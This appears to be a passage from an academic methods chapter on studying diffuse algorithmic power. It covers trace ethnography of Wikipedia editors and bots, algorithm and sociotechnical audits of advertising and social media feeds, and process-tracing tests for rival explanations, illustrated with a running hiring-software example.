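The last step answers a version of Hesmondhalgh's criticism of infrastructure studies, that a dataset's origins do not prove its effects. For example, volunteers with narrow tastes rated LAION-Logos, but that dataset supplied only 6% of the predictor's training images, so it may have made no noticeable difference.

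An audit alone can find a disparity but cannot explain how it arose, as Taylor and colleagues point out, following Seaver. In a combined study, the history suggests causes and the audit tests them. Taylor and colleagues showed that the predictor favours realism and that photographs dominate its training data, but they did not train a version without the photographs to test whether one causes the other. If such a version still rated Cortès far above Picasso, the cause would have to be something else.

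Shirali and Hardt (2024), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, rebuilt ImageNet by selecting images from a LAION collection using only their captions. For the original, Mechanical Turk workers had looked at each picture before accepting it. The new version has 822,000 images in 915 of the 1,000 categories used in the ImageNet contest. Models trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on the new images.

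The new images do not seem to have been harder, since a model that had not been trained on ImageNet did almost equally well on both sets. But pictures within a category resembled each other more in ImageNet than in the new set. Shirali and Hardt suspected that workers had preferred typical-looking examples. They tested this with a later replica of ImageNet that recorded how many workers had accepted each picture. The pictures that fewer workers had accepted were more like the caption-based set. This is good evidence that the labelling procedure, which Denton and colleagues had criticised from a study of documents, affected what models learned.

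A training dataset's history is still evidence about models rather than people. In the hiring case, the ranking model's training data are the logistics company's past interview choices. Suppose a history found that one manager had made most of them in a single unusual year. The vendor could refit the model without that year and rank the 900 applications again. If the applicant with the career gap then moved into the first 50, the recruiter would have read her application, so the manager's choices would have affected her. If she stayed near 61st place, those choices would not explain her rejection.

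## Trace ethnography: reading logs in their context

People who use a finished model seldom learn the history of its dataset, but records of what those people did may supply some of the missing information. Hiring software could log when the recruiter opened each application, so a researcher could see that she stopped at the 50th. The same log might list the other 850 applicants as "rejected by recruiter", although she never saw their applications and the software sent the rejection emails. A researcher who did not know how the office used the software would probably believe the log.

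Trace ethnography is a way to avoid such mistakes. *Trace Ethnography* (Geiger and Ribes, 2011) describes it as combining "the richness of participant-observation with the wealth of data in logs" to reconstruct what people do in systems spread across many places. Geiger and Ribes's materials include version histories, institutional records, conversation transcripts and source code, according to extracts in *Methods*, a draft chapter on Wikipedia research. The method suits groups whose members rarely meet, because an observer sitting beside one member would miss most of the work.

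### Learning to read traces

In 2009 Stuart Geiger, a master's student and long-time Wikipedia contributor, could tell from the site's records of changes what people were doing. His supervisor, David Ribes, could not, because he had never contributed to Wikipedia. Geiger's *Trace Ethnography: A Retrospective* illustrates the difference with the code "db-a7", which editors add to an article they consider unfit for the encyclopedia. The code puts a red notice on the page and alerts administrators, any of whom can then delete the article without further discussion.

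Anyone except the article's creator may remove the code requesting deletion, and whoever wants the article deleted must then use a slower procedure. If the creator removes it, other editors put it back. Both removals appear in the log as a user deleting a few characters, so an experienced editor would check who created the article before deciding what had happened.

Geiger learned these rules when somebody nominated one of his articles for deletion, and later by nominating other people's. *Trace literacy* is this ability to read and leave records as members of the community do. It lets a researcher write what the anthropologist Clifford Geertz called *thick description*, an account with enough context to distinguish a wink from a twitch, though the eyelid moves the same way in both. A thin description of the log entry would record only that a user deleted a short code at 2.02 p.m., while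 a thick one would explain that the author of a doubtful article tried to save it by breaking a rule that newcomers often don't know.

Geiger thinks the word "ethnography" is probably wrong if the people in a community do not rely on traces in their own everyday work. The hiring log is a doubtful case by this test because the recruiter never looks at it. A researcher could still analyse the log, but would need to sit with her to learn what the entries meant. The vendor's engineers would suit the method better if they coordinate their work through bug reports and records of code changes.

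### How editors and programs blocked a vandal

*The Work of Sustaining Order in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Ribes, 2010) used traces to reconstruct how an anonymous user who was vandalizing articles lost the right to edit. According to *Working Within Wikipedia* (Geiger, 2009), anonymous users committed 80 to 95% of vandalism at the time, but there was strong resistance to banning anonymous editing. Administrators instead imposed 500 to 1,000 temporary blocks a day.

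Many of the volunteers who looked for vandalism used Huggle, a program that showed them recent edits in a queue. With one click, a volunteer could undo an edit, warn whoever made it and move on to the next. According to the paper's description of the queue, quoted in Vaseva's notes, Huggle by default gave priority to edits that removed a lot of text, treated anonymous users as more suspicious than registered ones, and put edits by users with previous warnings at the top. It did not show edits by bots or other Huggle users.

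In the case Geiger and Ribes studied, the user had already received one warning when their large deletion appeared in many volunteers' queues. A green "1" beside the article's name showed the warning. Warnings had four levels, and most anti-vandalism programs raised the level automatically, so volunteers who had never spoken to each other could add to the same count. Administrators generally would not block anyone with fewer than four warnings.

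One volunteer used Huggle to report the user on a page that administrators monitor, and the program attached three earlier edits as evidence. When he caught the user again, Huggle could only add the new incident to his existing report. The program also alerted an administrator to the report and gave him the option to block the user. A bot later removed another volunteer's report, which had become obsolete. The sequence took less than 15 minutes and involved no explicit coordination among the volunteers, according to Abraham's summary of the paper (2020).

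A fieldworker sitting beside any one volunteer would have seen only a few clicks. Geiger and Ribes could connect the actions of different volunteers because every Wikipedia edit has a permanent page, called a diff, that shows who changed what and when. The warnings and reports linked to these pages.

The administrator had the power to refuse to block this user, but he was relying on a count of other people's judgements, which depended on whose edits they had looked at. A registered user who made the same deletions would have ranked lower in the queue and might have collected warnings more slowly. Volunteers with the time and skill could change the ranking in their own copies of Huggle, and its developers could presumably have changed the default for everyone. Researchers cannot tell from the traces of one case how many anonymous users were blocked because of that default.

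### Do Wikipedia's bots fight?

Wikipedia's *bots* are programs that volunteers run from separate accounts to do repetitive work such as fixing links and removing spam. In *Even good bots fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) analysed all edits in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010 to see whether bots conflict with each other. They measured conflict by *reverts*, in which one account undoes another's edit by restoring an earlier version of the page.

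On English Wikipedia, each bot reverted other bots an average of 105 times over the decade studied, compared with three times for humans. Pairs of bots also reverted each other back more often than pairs of people did, though usually more slowly. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that bots designed to collaborate "may end up in continuous disagreement", probably because their owners had no formal way to coordinate. If so, this would be a small case of diffuse power, in which volunteers who each ran a helpful program together caused a conflict that none of them wanted.

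In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) argued that reverts between bots usually mean something other than conflict. Reverts were still a reasonable measure to try, because earlier researchers had found that they predicted the conflicts between human editors that Wikipedians had identified by hand.

#### Two misleading cases

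One of their examples is an apparent fight between Xqbot and DarknessBot, which the first study's researchers had mentioned in interviews. In July 2008 an editor replaced the hyphen in the title of the article "Japan-United States relations" with a longer dash, and the old title became a *redirect*, a page that automatically sends readers to the article. In February 2009 a second editor put spaces around the dash. Readers who used the oldest title now had to pass through two redirects, so Xqbot changed the first one to point directly to the article. Seven months later, a third editor removed the spaces, citing the style guide. DarknessBot then updated the redirect, which restored exactly the text that Xqbot had replaced.

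DarknessBot and Xqbot were running the same code to clean up after people who disagreed about a dash in an article's title, but by the usual definition DarknessBot had reverted Xqbot. Its edit was one of 25 such reverts within a few minutes, because many other titles also led to the article.

The other, much larger example is Addbot, a bot that undid 146,614 edits by other bots on English Wikipedia in 20 days in March 2013. The undone edits had added links to the same article in other languages. Wikipedia had begun to store these links in a central database, Wikidata. Addbot's operator, Adam Shoreland, had asked the Bot Approvals Group for permission on 14 February and received it within two days. He also got approval from other language editions and set up a public page to track the work. Addbot ran too late to be in the first study's data, but the study's method would have counted its work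 as conflict.

#### The count

Geiger and Halfaker found 561,936 reverts of one bot by another in articles across seven language editions of Wikipedia between 2001 and 2016. In 93.9% of cases, the other bot did not revert back on the same article, and only 1.48% of the reverts belonged to exchanges of more than two. The median delay before a revert was 62 days, a long time if the bots were in conflict. Geiger and Halfaker classified 95.8% of the reverts as maintenance of redirects or of links between languages.

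The table, calculated from their figures, shows how much the definition of conflict matters.

| What counts as conflict | Reverts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any revert of one bot by another | 561,936 | 100% |
| The same two bots reverted each other on the same article | 33,832 | 6.0% |
| As above, and the revert came within 180 days of the edit | 30,642 | 5.5% |
| As above, leaving out work classified as routine | 3,007 | 0.5% |

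The last step reduces the total by about nine-tenths, and it depends on the researchers' judgement rather than on timing or repetition. Most of what it removes is link maintenance, more than half of which took place outside English Wikipedia. Geiger and Halfaker acknowledge that they know the other editions less well. Their more cautious estimate, that at most 4% of the reverts were conflict, is easier to defend.

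The comparison with the first study is slightly uneven because Geiger and Halfaker's data include 2013, when the move to Wikidata produced a huge number of one-off removals. A count restricted to 2001–2010 would be a fairer test. Tsvetkova and colleagues had reported that most of the disagreement was between bots that maintained links between languages, and that it had probably ended by 2013. The two teams therefore agree on more than the press coverage suggested. They disagree mainly over whether the bots' work was conflict at all, and the redirect example strongly supports Geiger and Halfaker's view.

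#### Real fights, and who could stop them

Some conflicts between bots were real. From April 2010 to October 2012, Mathbot kept adding links to lists of mathematical topics in a long format, and FrescoBot kept shortening them. They reverted each other 41 times before anyone noticed. In another case, an administrator set one bot to move articles about Super Nintendo games to a new category but forgot to update a page that a second bot relied on, so the second bot moved them all back.

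Nobody had chosen either result. But each bot had a known operator who could change it, and any administrator could temporarily block a bot that malfunctioned. Mathbot's developer fixed the link format once somebody pointed out the problem. For more than two years, the effect had no holder because nobody knew about it, much like the career-gap default. Geiger and Halfaker found no bot conflict that Wikipedians had not already identified and resolved. The edit log alone could not have shown this, because the evidence was in approval requests and discussions between developers.

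### From a log to a finding

Geiger and Halfaker moved back and forth between counting and close reading. Their work suggests a procedure for other logs.

1. Define the event. They counted a revert only if it restored a page to exactly its earlier text. They also compiled a new list of 6,522 bot accounts, since searching for "bot" in usernames would miss accounts such as ArticleGrinder.
2. Count it in ways that might separate different kinds of activity. They measured the delay before each revert and how often the same two bots reverted each other on one article.
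3. Sample cases from the extremes and the middle of each distribution. Long exchanges led them to real fights, while typical cases led them to routine maintenance. They also looked up cases they remembered from their own years on Wikipedia.
4. Reconstruct each case from linked records. Starting from one revert, they looked up what had changed, the bot's other edits, its application for approval, any complaints and the policies in force at the time.
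5. Check the interpretation with members. Each researcher checked the other's reading, and they consulted other Wikipedians about some cases.
6. Recode the whole set. They wrote more than 60 search patterns for the short summaries that accompany edits, and used them to sort the reverts by purpose. They then inspected a random sample of each type, corrected the patterns and returned to whatever remained unclassified.

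The last two steps can expose mistakes in the earlier ones. One of Geiger and Halfaker's patterns identified link maintenance by matching links to other language editions. They found in the samples that some bots included links to their own edition for unrelated reasons, so they excluded those links.

For the hiring software, the event might be the rejection of an application that nobody had opened. A researcher could count these rejections for each vacancy, then examine some vacancies where the recruiter opened every application, some where she opened almost none, and some in between. Recruiters might explain that they sometimes read applications in a downloaded file, and the software would record those applications as unopened. The researcher would then have to identify those downloads and recount.

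### What the records leave out

Traces exist only for what a platform records. Someone who reads an article and decides not to correct it does not appear in Wikipedia's edit history, and neither does a private conversation between two administrators. Counting reverts between bots would also miss some disputes about bots, such as the one over HagermanBot that Geiger describes in a chapter of *Critical Point of View* (2011). The bot began adding signatures to unsigned comments in December 2006. Editors had long done this by hand, though not always and sometimes days later. When the bot did it every time and immediately, people objected, and the eventual compromise let them opt out.

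Platforms also change what they record. Wikipedia often removed the official bot status of retired bots, and before November 2011 its software kept no history of these removals. A researcher who relied on the current list of bots would therefore mistake some old bots for people. Geiger and Halfaker found 2,529 bot accounts in the official tables and another 3,993 in lists that editors had compiled.

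People write many traces for an audience, and those traces can be wrong. English Wikipedia requires bots to leave informative summaries of their edits, but these describe what the developer meant the bot to do. In July 2016, Cyberbot II was supposed to add archived copies to references with dead links. A bug made it delete parts of the references instead, and AnomieBOT kept repairing them. The two bots reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages, while Cyberbot II continued to label its edits "Rescuing 1 sources". People have more reason than bots to write flattering summaries. Researchers can check both kinds of summary by comparing a sample with the actual edits.

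Readers also have to trust the researcher's knowledge of the community. Geiger and Halfaker each had more than ten years' experience on Wikipedia. Both had worked for the foundation that runs it, and Halfaker still did. People this involved might too readily see a quarrel as normal cooperation. Geiger and Halfaker published their code, search patterns and samples of the edits, so a sceptic can check at least the easier judgements.

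#### Consent

Informed consent is often impossible in trace ethnography, because the people who left the traces may have moved on or be anonymous. *Methods* notes that Geiger and Ribes recognised this problem, and also that adding context to traces can invade people's privacy. One harmless edit reveals little about its author, but hundreds of edits, read together with their times and the arguments around them, may identify that person.

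Trace ethnographers usually combine traces with interviews, but *A Forensic Qualitative Analysis of Contributions to Wikipedia from Anonymity Seeking Users* (2019) examined people who were deliberately hiding their identities, so the researchers instead reconstructed the timeline and effects of their edits from the records. *Characterizing Online Vandalism* (2020) drew on a sample of edits by users of Tor, software that conceals a person's network address. An ethics board at the University of Washington decided that this was not human subjects research because the data were public and the author had no contact with anyone. The author still left out most names and paraphrased some quotations to make people harder to identify.

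These precautions prevent readers from looking up a paraphrased edit to check the interpretation. Geiger and Halfaker linked to many of the records they used, which was easier to justify because most of them concerned programs whose operators had publicly asked for approval. For records about private individuals, it is probably better to let a second researcher inspect the originals in confidence.

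### What counting does better

A purely quantitative study can include far more cases. Software can detect reverts in any language, so Tsvetkova and colleagues could compare 13 editions without years of experience in each. They found that bots on German Wikipedia reverted each other 24 times on average and those on Portuguese Wikipedia 185 times, but that the difference disappeared once they allowed for how much the bots edited. A trace ethnographer who knew only the German edition would have had no reason to make this comparison. Yasseri (2017), in *Even good bots fight and a typology of Internet bots*, considers this scale one of the study's main merits.

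Researchers can also use counts to decide where to look. Geiger and Halfaker would have had little chance of finding Cyberbot II's 15 damaged pages by browsing, but the pages stood out for their number of reverts. Other researchers can repeat a count from the same data, whereas the quality of a thick description depends on the writer's judgement.

Counting can also measure how much a system matters. Geiger had argued in several papers that Wikipedia depended on its bots, but reconstructing individual cases could not show what would have happened without the bots. ClueBot NG, one of the most active anti-vandalism bots, broke down four times in the first half of 2011. Geiger's *When the Levee Breaks* used these outages to test the claim by measuring how quickly bots, people with assisted tools and people without them reviewed edits.

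## Algorithm audits and sociotechnical audits

Geiger could measure what ClueBot NG normally did because the bot happened to break down. In an algorithm audit, researchers do not need to wait for a breakdown because they vary the inputs themselves. The method descends from tests for racial discrimination that economists at the US housing department developed in the 1970s. In correspondence studies of hiring, for example, researchers often put names such as Emily and Lakisha on otherwise equivalent CVs.

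In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed similar tests for internet platforms. They expected more resistance than earlier auditors had met. A housing audit estimates how common discrimination is among many landlords without needing to name any of them, whereas an audit of web search mostly examines one company, Google.

### Five audit designs

Sandvig and colleagues described five designs, which differ mainly in what the researcher controls.

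| Design | What the researcher does | What it isolates | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the program | The rules as written | What the rules do with real data |
| Survey of users | Asks people what a platform showed them, or collects their records | The experience of real users | Causes, since the researcher varies nothing, and whatever people forget or hide |
| Scraping | Sends automated requests and saves the replies | What the system returns for each request | Causes, and results that depend on a user's history |
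| Sock-puppet accounts | Runs false accounts that differ in one respect | The effect of that one difference on the outputs | How real people would react to the outputs |
| Recruited users | Has people carry out set tasks and save the results | Differences in output between people or places | What those people would have done unprompted |

A code audit suits simple rules. American Airlines owned SABRE, a reservation system that listed many airlines' flights, and travel agents tended to book whichever flight came first. The company often put its own flights at the top even when they were slower and more expensive. In 1984 a US regulator required such systems to disclose their ranking criteria and weights to anyone who asked. Modern code is harder to interpret. When Reddit published part of its ranking code, expert programmers disagreed in public about what it did. Some of them tested it by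 feeding data into it, which is close to the other audit designs.

Surveys depend on respondents' memory and honesty. Sandvig and colleagues report that some surveys on other subjects have had error rates as high as 50% when researchers compared answers with behaviour. Scraping avoids this problem, but it usually describes a system's outputs without explaining them. A journalist at *The Atlantic* requested one Netflix page after another and found 76,897 micro-genres of film. The result showed which categories existed, but not which viewers Netflix offered them to.

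Sock puppet audits, which use fake accounts, give researchers the most control. *Sociotechnical Audits* (Lam, Pandit and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, AdFisher, which ran accounts that behaved identically. Google's advertising system showed more advertisements for high-paying jobs to the accounts registered as male. Because no real people used the accounts, AdFisher's researchers could not learn whether any woman missed a job as a result.

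Sandvig and colleagues considered audits using recruited users the most promising design, partly for legal reasons. In 2014, they thought a program that posed as a user was probably illegal under American computer-fraud law, but a person paid to do the same thing was probably not breaking it. Courts have since interpreted that law more narrowly, but many platforms still forbid automated access in their terms of service.

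### From outputs to people

Suppose a researcher submits 200 pairs of invented applications to the hiring software. The applications in each pair are identical except that one has an eight-month gap between jobs, and that one always scores lower. This would be strong evidence that the software penalises gaps. But at a firm with 30 applicants, where the recruiter reads every application and ignores the software's ranking, the penalty would not affect the recruiter's decisions.

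Lam and colleagues add that an audit of outputs cannot capture how people interpret them, or how people's reactions then alter the system. Their sociotechnical audit therefore pairs the algorithm audit with a *user audit*, in which researchers change what people receive and measure how they respond.

An output audit is sometimes enough. Facebook's tools once let advertisers target housing and job advertisements in discriminatory ways, which broke American law whether or not anyone could show who had missed out on a home or job. Some user audits would be indefensible; for example, no court would let researchers assign judges different risk tools for real sentencing decisions to see who went to prison.

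### The advertisement-swap study

Lam and colleagues used their method to test whether people respond better to advertisements targeted at them. They recruited Americans who regularly browsed the web on a computer. Of the 402 people who set up the software, 244 finished the two-week study. A browser extension recorded 537,945 advertisements across all the sites participants visited, including those shown to people who later dropped out.

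In the first week, the extension only collected data. The team had paired participants at random, and in the second week the extension replaced each person's advertisements with ones it had collected from their partner. Participants therefore still saw a realistic selection of advertisements that had been targeted at someone else.

After each week, participants rated from 1 to 7 how interested they were in the advertisements and how well the advertisements represented them. They first rated a collage of up to 40 advertisements from that week, then up to 24 individual ones. The last column of the table gives Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

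| Measure | Own advertisements, week 1 | Partner's advertisements, week 2 | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest, collage | 3.89 | 2.74 | 0.56 |
| Representation, collage | 4.10 | 2.77 | 0.63 |
| Interest, individual advertisements | 3.72 | 2.93 | 0.41 |
| Representation, individual advertisements | 3.90 | 3.14 | 0.40 |
| Correctly recognised | 40.9% | 43.0% | No significant difference |

Targeting clearly helped, though even people's own advertisements scored only about 4, the neutral midpoint. Interest fell further among women (1.34 points) than among men (0.93), so ending targeting might affect some groups more than others. The 244 participants clicked on only 123 of the 67,402 advertisements they viewed, too few for clicks to be much use.

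Participants rated some of their partner's advertisements after the first week, before they had received any of them. By the end of the second week, their interest in the partner's advertisements had risen by 16.9% and their feeling of being represented by them had risen by 17.7%. Ratings of their own advertisements hardly changed (interest fell by 1.6% and representation rose by 2.0%). Lam and colleagues suggest that targeting may work partly because people see similar advertisements repeatedly. If so, advertisers help to create the tastes they think they have detected, though each only wants to sell a product.

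This evidence is only suggestive. Everybody's advertisements changed in the same week, so there was no control group that kept its own. Ratings of people's own advertisements stayed stable, which makes a general drift in scores unlikely. But the week made no significant difference to interest or representation in a statistical model of all the individual ratings. The rise appeared only when the team looked at the partner's advertisements separately.

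### Experiments on social media feeds

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar technique to X. *Affective polarization* is hostility towards the opposing party. The detailed figures here come from a preprint of the same study, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024).

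The team recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans during the 2024 presidential campaign. Their feeds stayed unchanged for the first three days. Over the next seven days, a browser extension intercepted each feed and sent it to a server, where a language model scored the political posts on eight attitudes, such as support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile. The extension moved hostile posts far down the feed in one experiment, with 727 people, and inserted extra ones in the other, with 529. Each experiment had a control group with an unaltered feed.

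Afterwards, participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who had seen more were 2.48 degrees cooler than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, but the two results are more convincing together than either is alone, because opposite changes to the feed had opposite effects. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that each effect equals at least three years of the recent rise in American polarization. In short surveys within the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts were about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale, but the team found no effect on emotions in the survey after the experiment.

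*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a much larger experiment, found a smaller effect. It compared five new ranking methods with the platforms' own in the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. Two of the methods relied on newer classifiers in Jigsaw's Perspective service, and Jigsaw paid part of their cost.

Across the five methods, an index of polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this with Piccardi's 2.1 degrees, although that figure covers only feelings towards the other party. The estimated effects of all five methods were in the same direction, and two were statistically significant on their own. But the team found no effect on support for partisan violence, empathy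 between the parties or knowledge of the news, and participants reported slightly worse experiences online. Six months of altered feeds thus had no more effect than one week did in Piccardi's earlier study. This is some evidence against the idea that such effects build up steadily, though the two teams changed the feeds in different ways.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found a lasting effect on political opinions. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the platform's algorithmic feed or to a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. Seven weeks later, switching feeds in either direction had not affected polarization. But among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one had moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on policy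 and current events. For example, 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

Switching the algorithm off did not have the opposite effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, which they keep following after it is switched off. At the end, 11.7% of those who had switched it on followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had not. An earlier experiment, run with Meta in 2020, moved Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed and found no effect on their political attitudes. That experiment could not have detected an influence that outlasts the algorithm, though many people took its result as good news about algorithms.

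The asymmetry could instead reflect differences between the users who had been on each feed. Only 24% had been on the chronological feed, which people had to choose, and they were older and better educated than the rest. The asymmetry remained when the team adjusted for such differences, but these users may also have differed in ways nobody measured. If Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is right, X can switch its algorithm off, but doing so would not undo the change in people's views.

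### Choices in an audit with users

The four experiments made quite different choices.

| Study | What the researchers assigned at random | Length | Participants at the start and end | Conduct measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lam and colleagues | The partner whose advertisements each person received | 2 weeks | 402 to 244 | Views and clicks |
| Piccardi and colleagues | An altered or unaltered feed | 10 days | 1,662 to 1,256 | Time on X, posts, reposts and likes |
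| Gauthier and colleagues | An algorithmic or chronological feed | 7 weeks | 6,043 to 4,965 | Use of X and accounts followed |
| Stray and colleagues | One of five rankings, or the platform's own | 6 months | 17,095 installed the extension; 3,739 responses to the last survey | Time on each platform, posts and other engagement |

The unit of randomisation matters most when people compete or communicate with each other. Suppose a researcher switched off the career-gap default for a random half of the people with gaps who applied for the planning job. The recruiter would still read only 50 applications, so applicants who moved up would push others down, including some people with gaps whom the software still penalised. The difference between the two halves would then exaggerate the effect of switching the default off for everyone. Statisticians call it *interference* when one participant's treatment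 affects another's result. Randomising whole vacancies instead of applicants would avoid most of this interference.

Participants scattered across a huge social media platform seldom affect each other. This keeps the comparison clean, but it doesn't show what would happen if their friends' feeds changed too. In *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, a practical guide to the method, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that browser extensions cannot be used for experiments that must change whole groups' experiences together.

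How long a study should run depends on how quickly people adjust. Lam and colleagues recommend at least four weeks, because people's acclimation to new advertisements might later level off or reverse. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience suggesting that users take about three months to adapt to a new ranking. Researchers can also measure the same outcome several times, as Piccardi's team did, to distinguish a passing mood from a lasting attitude.

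Most of these studies mainly measure ratings and opinions rather than conduct. The change in whom people followed on X is better evidence of power than a two-degree change in warmth, because following someone is conduct. Conduct is often harder to measure because it is rare, like clicks, or happens elsewhere, like voting. A study can combine a common action that software records with a survey answer that helps interpret it. In the hiring case, software could record which applications a recruiter opens, and she could explain in a survey why she stopped opening them.

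Attrition biases a comparison if the treatment drives people away. In Gauthier's study, 22.7% of those who had to change feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9% of those who did not. The team calculated how far this could have distorted the results and concluded that it did not explain them. Other participants may stay in a study but ignore their instructions. About 85% of Gauthier's participants said they mostly or always kept to their assigned feed. The main analysis compared people by assigned feed, whether or not they used it, because people who comply may differ from those who do not. Analyzing by assignment usually makes the effect look smaller than it is for people who comply.

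#### Ethics and terms of service

Traditional discrimination audits do not ask employers for consent, because employers who knew about the test would behave differently. Sandvig and colleagues accept the lack of consent only when the research question is important enough. In 2001, a business professor at Columbia University studied customer service by sending New York restaurants invented complaints of food poisoning, and the owners of two dozen restaurants sued.

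Users usually consent to sociotechnical audits, but the audits may still harm them. Piccardi's team increased some participants' exposure to hostile posts, and those participants became angrier and felt colder towards the other party. Researchers also cannot tell participants every detail in advance without affecting the results. In Piccardi's study, 74% of participants said afterwards that they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

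Other people affected by an experiment are seldom asked for consent. Advertisers did not agree to let Lam's extension replace their advertisements. Piccardi and colleagues warn in their guide that copying posts from one participant's feed into another's could expose private material. Browser makers can also restrict such studies, as Lam and colleagues expected Google's new rules for Chrome extensions to do.

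### Small experiments and large systems

The main objection to all this work is that an audit estimates the effect of one change on people who agreed to take part, while diffuse power works over years and through everyone at once. Better recruitment and weighting can partly correct for the reliance on volunteers, but the problems of time and scale are harder to solve.

Gauthier's experiment answers part of the objection about time because it switched the algorithm on for some people as well as off for others. Researchers could go further and keep surveying participants after an experiment ends. With a platform's help, they could also keep a random group of new users off an algorithm from their first day and compare them with other users years later. Neither design would measure the effects on people who have used these systems since childhood.

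The scale of an experiment matters because the people who write posts also respond to algorithms. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to reduce polarization more if a whole platform adopted them, since politicians and journalists would then have a reason to write more constructively. This is plausible, but creators can also adapt in unwelcome ways. Sandvig and colleagues describe how, in 2012, YouTube tended to recommend videos that their makers had marked as responses to popular ones. Some women attracted viewers and advertising income by marking videos with pictures of their cleavage as responses to topical videos. Nobody at YouTube had intended the recommendations to connect these videos with news and politics. A browser experiment on a few thousand viewers would not have revealed this behavior, because it would not have changed which videos earned money.

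A platform could measure some of these wider effects by changing the feeds of different shares of people in different communities, say none, a tenth, half or all. Comparing, across communities, the people whose own feeds had not changed would then show how far the effects spread. Outsiders would need the company's cooperation to do this. *Platform-supported Auditing of Social Media Algorithms for Public Interest* (2023) argues that existing external methods do not generalise well, and considers what new laws would require platforms to provide.

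Simulation is a substitute that needs fewer resources. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) fitted a model to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022. The model separates what the platform shows people from how they respond, so the researchers could change either for any share of users. The paper then measured *segregation*, the extent to which the accounts' audiences split into separate groups. A chronological feed reduced segregation in every simulation when all users had it, and in 86% of simulations when only a tenth did. Short videos that teach people to spot manipulation left segregation almost unchanged.

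Segregation is a property of the whole network, so experiments on scattered individuals would not have measured it. But Pisani and colleagues treat the politicians' and outlets' posts as fixed, so creators in the model cannot respond. Users in the model also cannot retweet an account they did not retweet the month before. The simulation therefore excludes new connections, which Gauthier and colleagues consider the main way the algorithm has a lasting effect. The simulation is useful for working out what a change might do at scale under these assumptions, and for choosing which changes to test on real people.

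Diffuse power also arises from several causes together, but most audits vary only one at a time. A *factorial* experiment varies two or more in every combination. In the hiring case, researchers could randomly assign each vacancy to have the default on or off, and either one recruiter or a team large enough to read every application. A single recruiter might read 12 of every 100 applications from people with gaps when the default is on, and 20 when it is off. The larger team would read all 100 either way. The default and the shortage of time would then be jointly responsible for the unread applications, and changing either one could get more of them read.

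## Testing whether an effect really has no single author

A factorial experiment could show why applications go unread, but it could not show that nobody arranged this. The vendor's sales team might have known for years that the default pushed people with career gaps down the list, and kept it because customers liked the results.

Researchers usually infer that nobody holds a power when they have shown that a system changes what people do but can't find a holder. A team that interviewed only the recruiter and the engineer, for example, would not have ruled out the sales team as the holder.

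### Four rival explanations

At least four other explanations could fit the same evidence. If a hidden party holds the power or a shared supplier causes the effect, the system does have power, but somebody may control it. The effect could also come from users' own demand or be a measurement artefact, in which case the system may have had little power.

| Rival explanation | What would confirm it | What would rule it out |
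|---|---|---|
| Concealed holder: somebody chose the effect, or knows of it and could reverse it | A message in which a person with authority orders the effect or decides to keep it | Evidence that each candidate did not know of the effect or could not change it |
| Shared supplier: many separate users depend on one company's product | The effect appears only among that company's customers, and changes when the company changes the product | The effect is equally large among users of unconnected products |
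| Users' own demand: people would do the same without the system | People randomly assigned to go without the system behave in the same way | Those people behave differently |
| Artefact of measurement: the effect comes from how researchers defined or recorded it | The effect disappears when researchers observe the behaviour directly | The effect remains under an independent measure |

Most of the apparent fights between Wikipedia's bots were artefacts of this kind. Hidden holders of power are harder to rule out, but a leader is sometimes visible in the data. Tveito (2019) examined the timing of price changes at almost all Norwegian petrol stations over 13.5 years. Prices jumped at irregular intervals until the largest chain led a switch to jumps every Monday. The second-largest chain later led a move to add a Thursday jump. Drivers might have noticed only that prices rose everywhere on the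 same days.

### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Political scientists use *process tracing* to explain individual cases by checking rival hypotheses against particular pieces of evidence. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) classifies these checks by what passing or failing them would show. A hypothesis must pass a *hoop test* to stay under consideration, but passing does not confirm it. Passing a *smoking-gun test* does confirm a hypothesis, while failing only weakens it somewhat.

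Suppose the hypothesis is that the sales team deliberately kept the career-gap default. Checking whether the team knew about the default is a hoop test, because it could not have kept the default deliberately without knowing about it. An email asking engineers to leave the default on because customers liked it would be a smoking gun. Finding no such email would prove little, since people often avoid putting such requests in writing.

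Real evidence is seldom this clear. Mahoney points out that when there is considerable doubt about a hoop or smoking-gun test, it becomes a "straw in the wind", which counts for or against a hypothesis without settling it. In a 2019 addendum, Collier recommends later work that replaces the all-or-nothing categories with probabilities.

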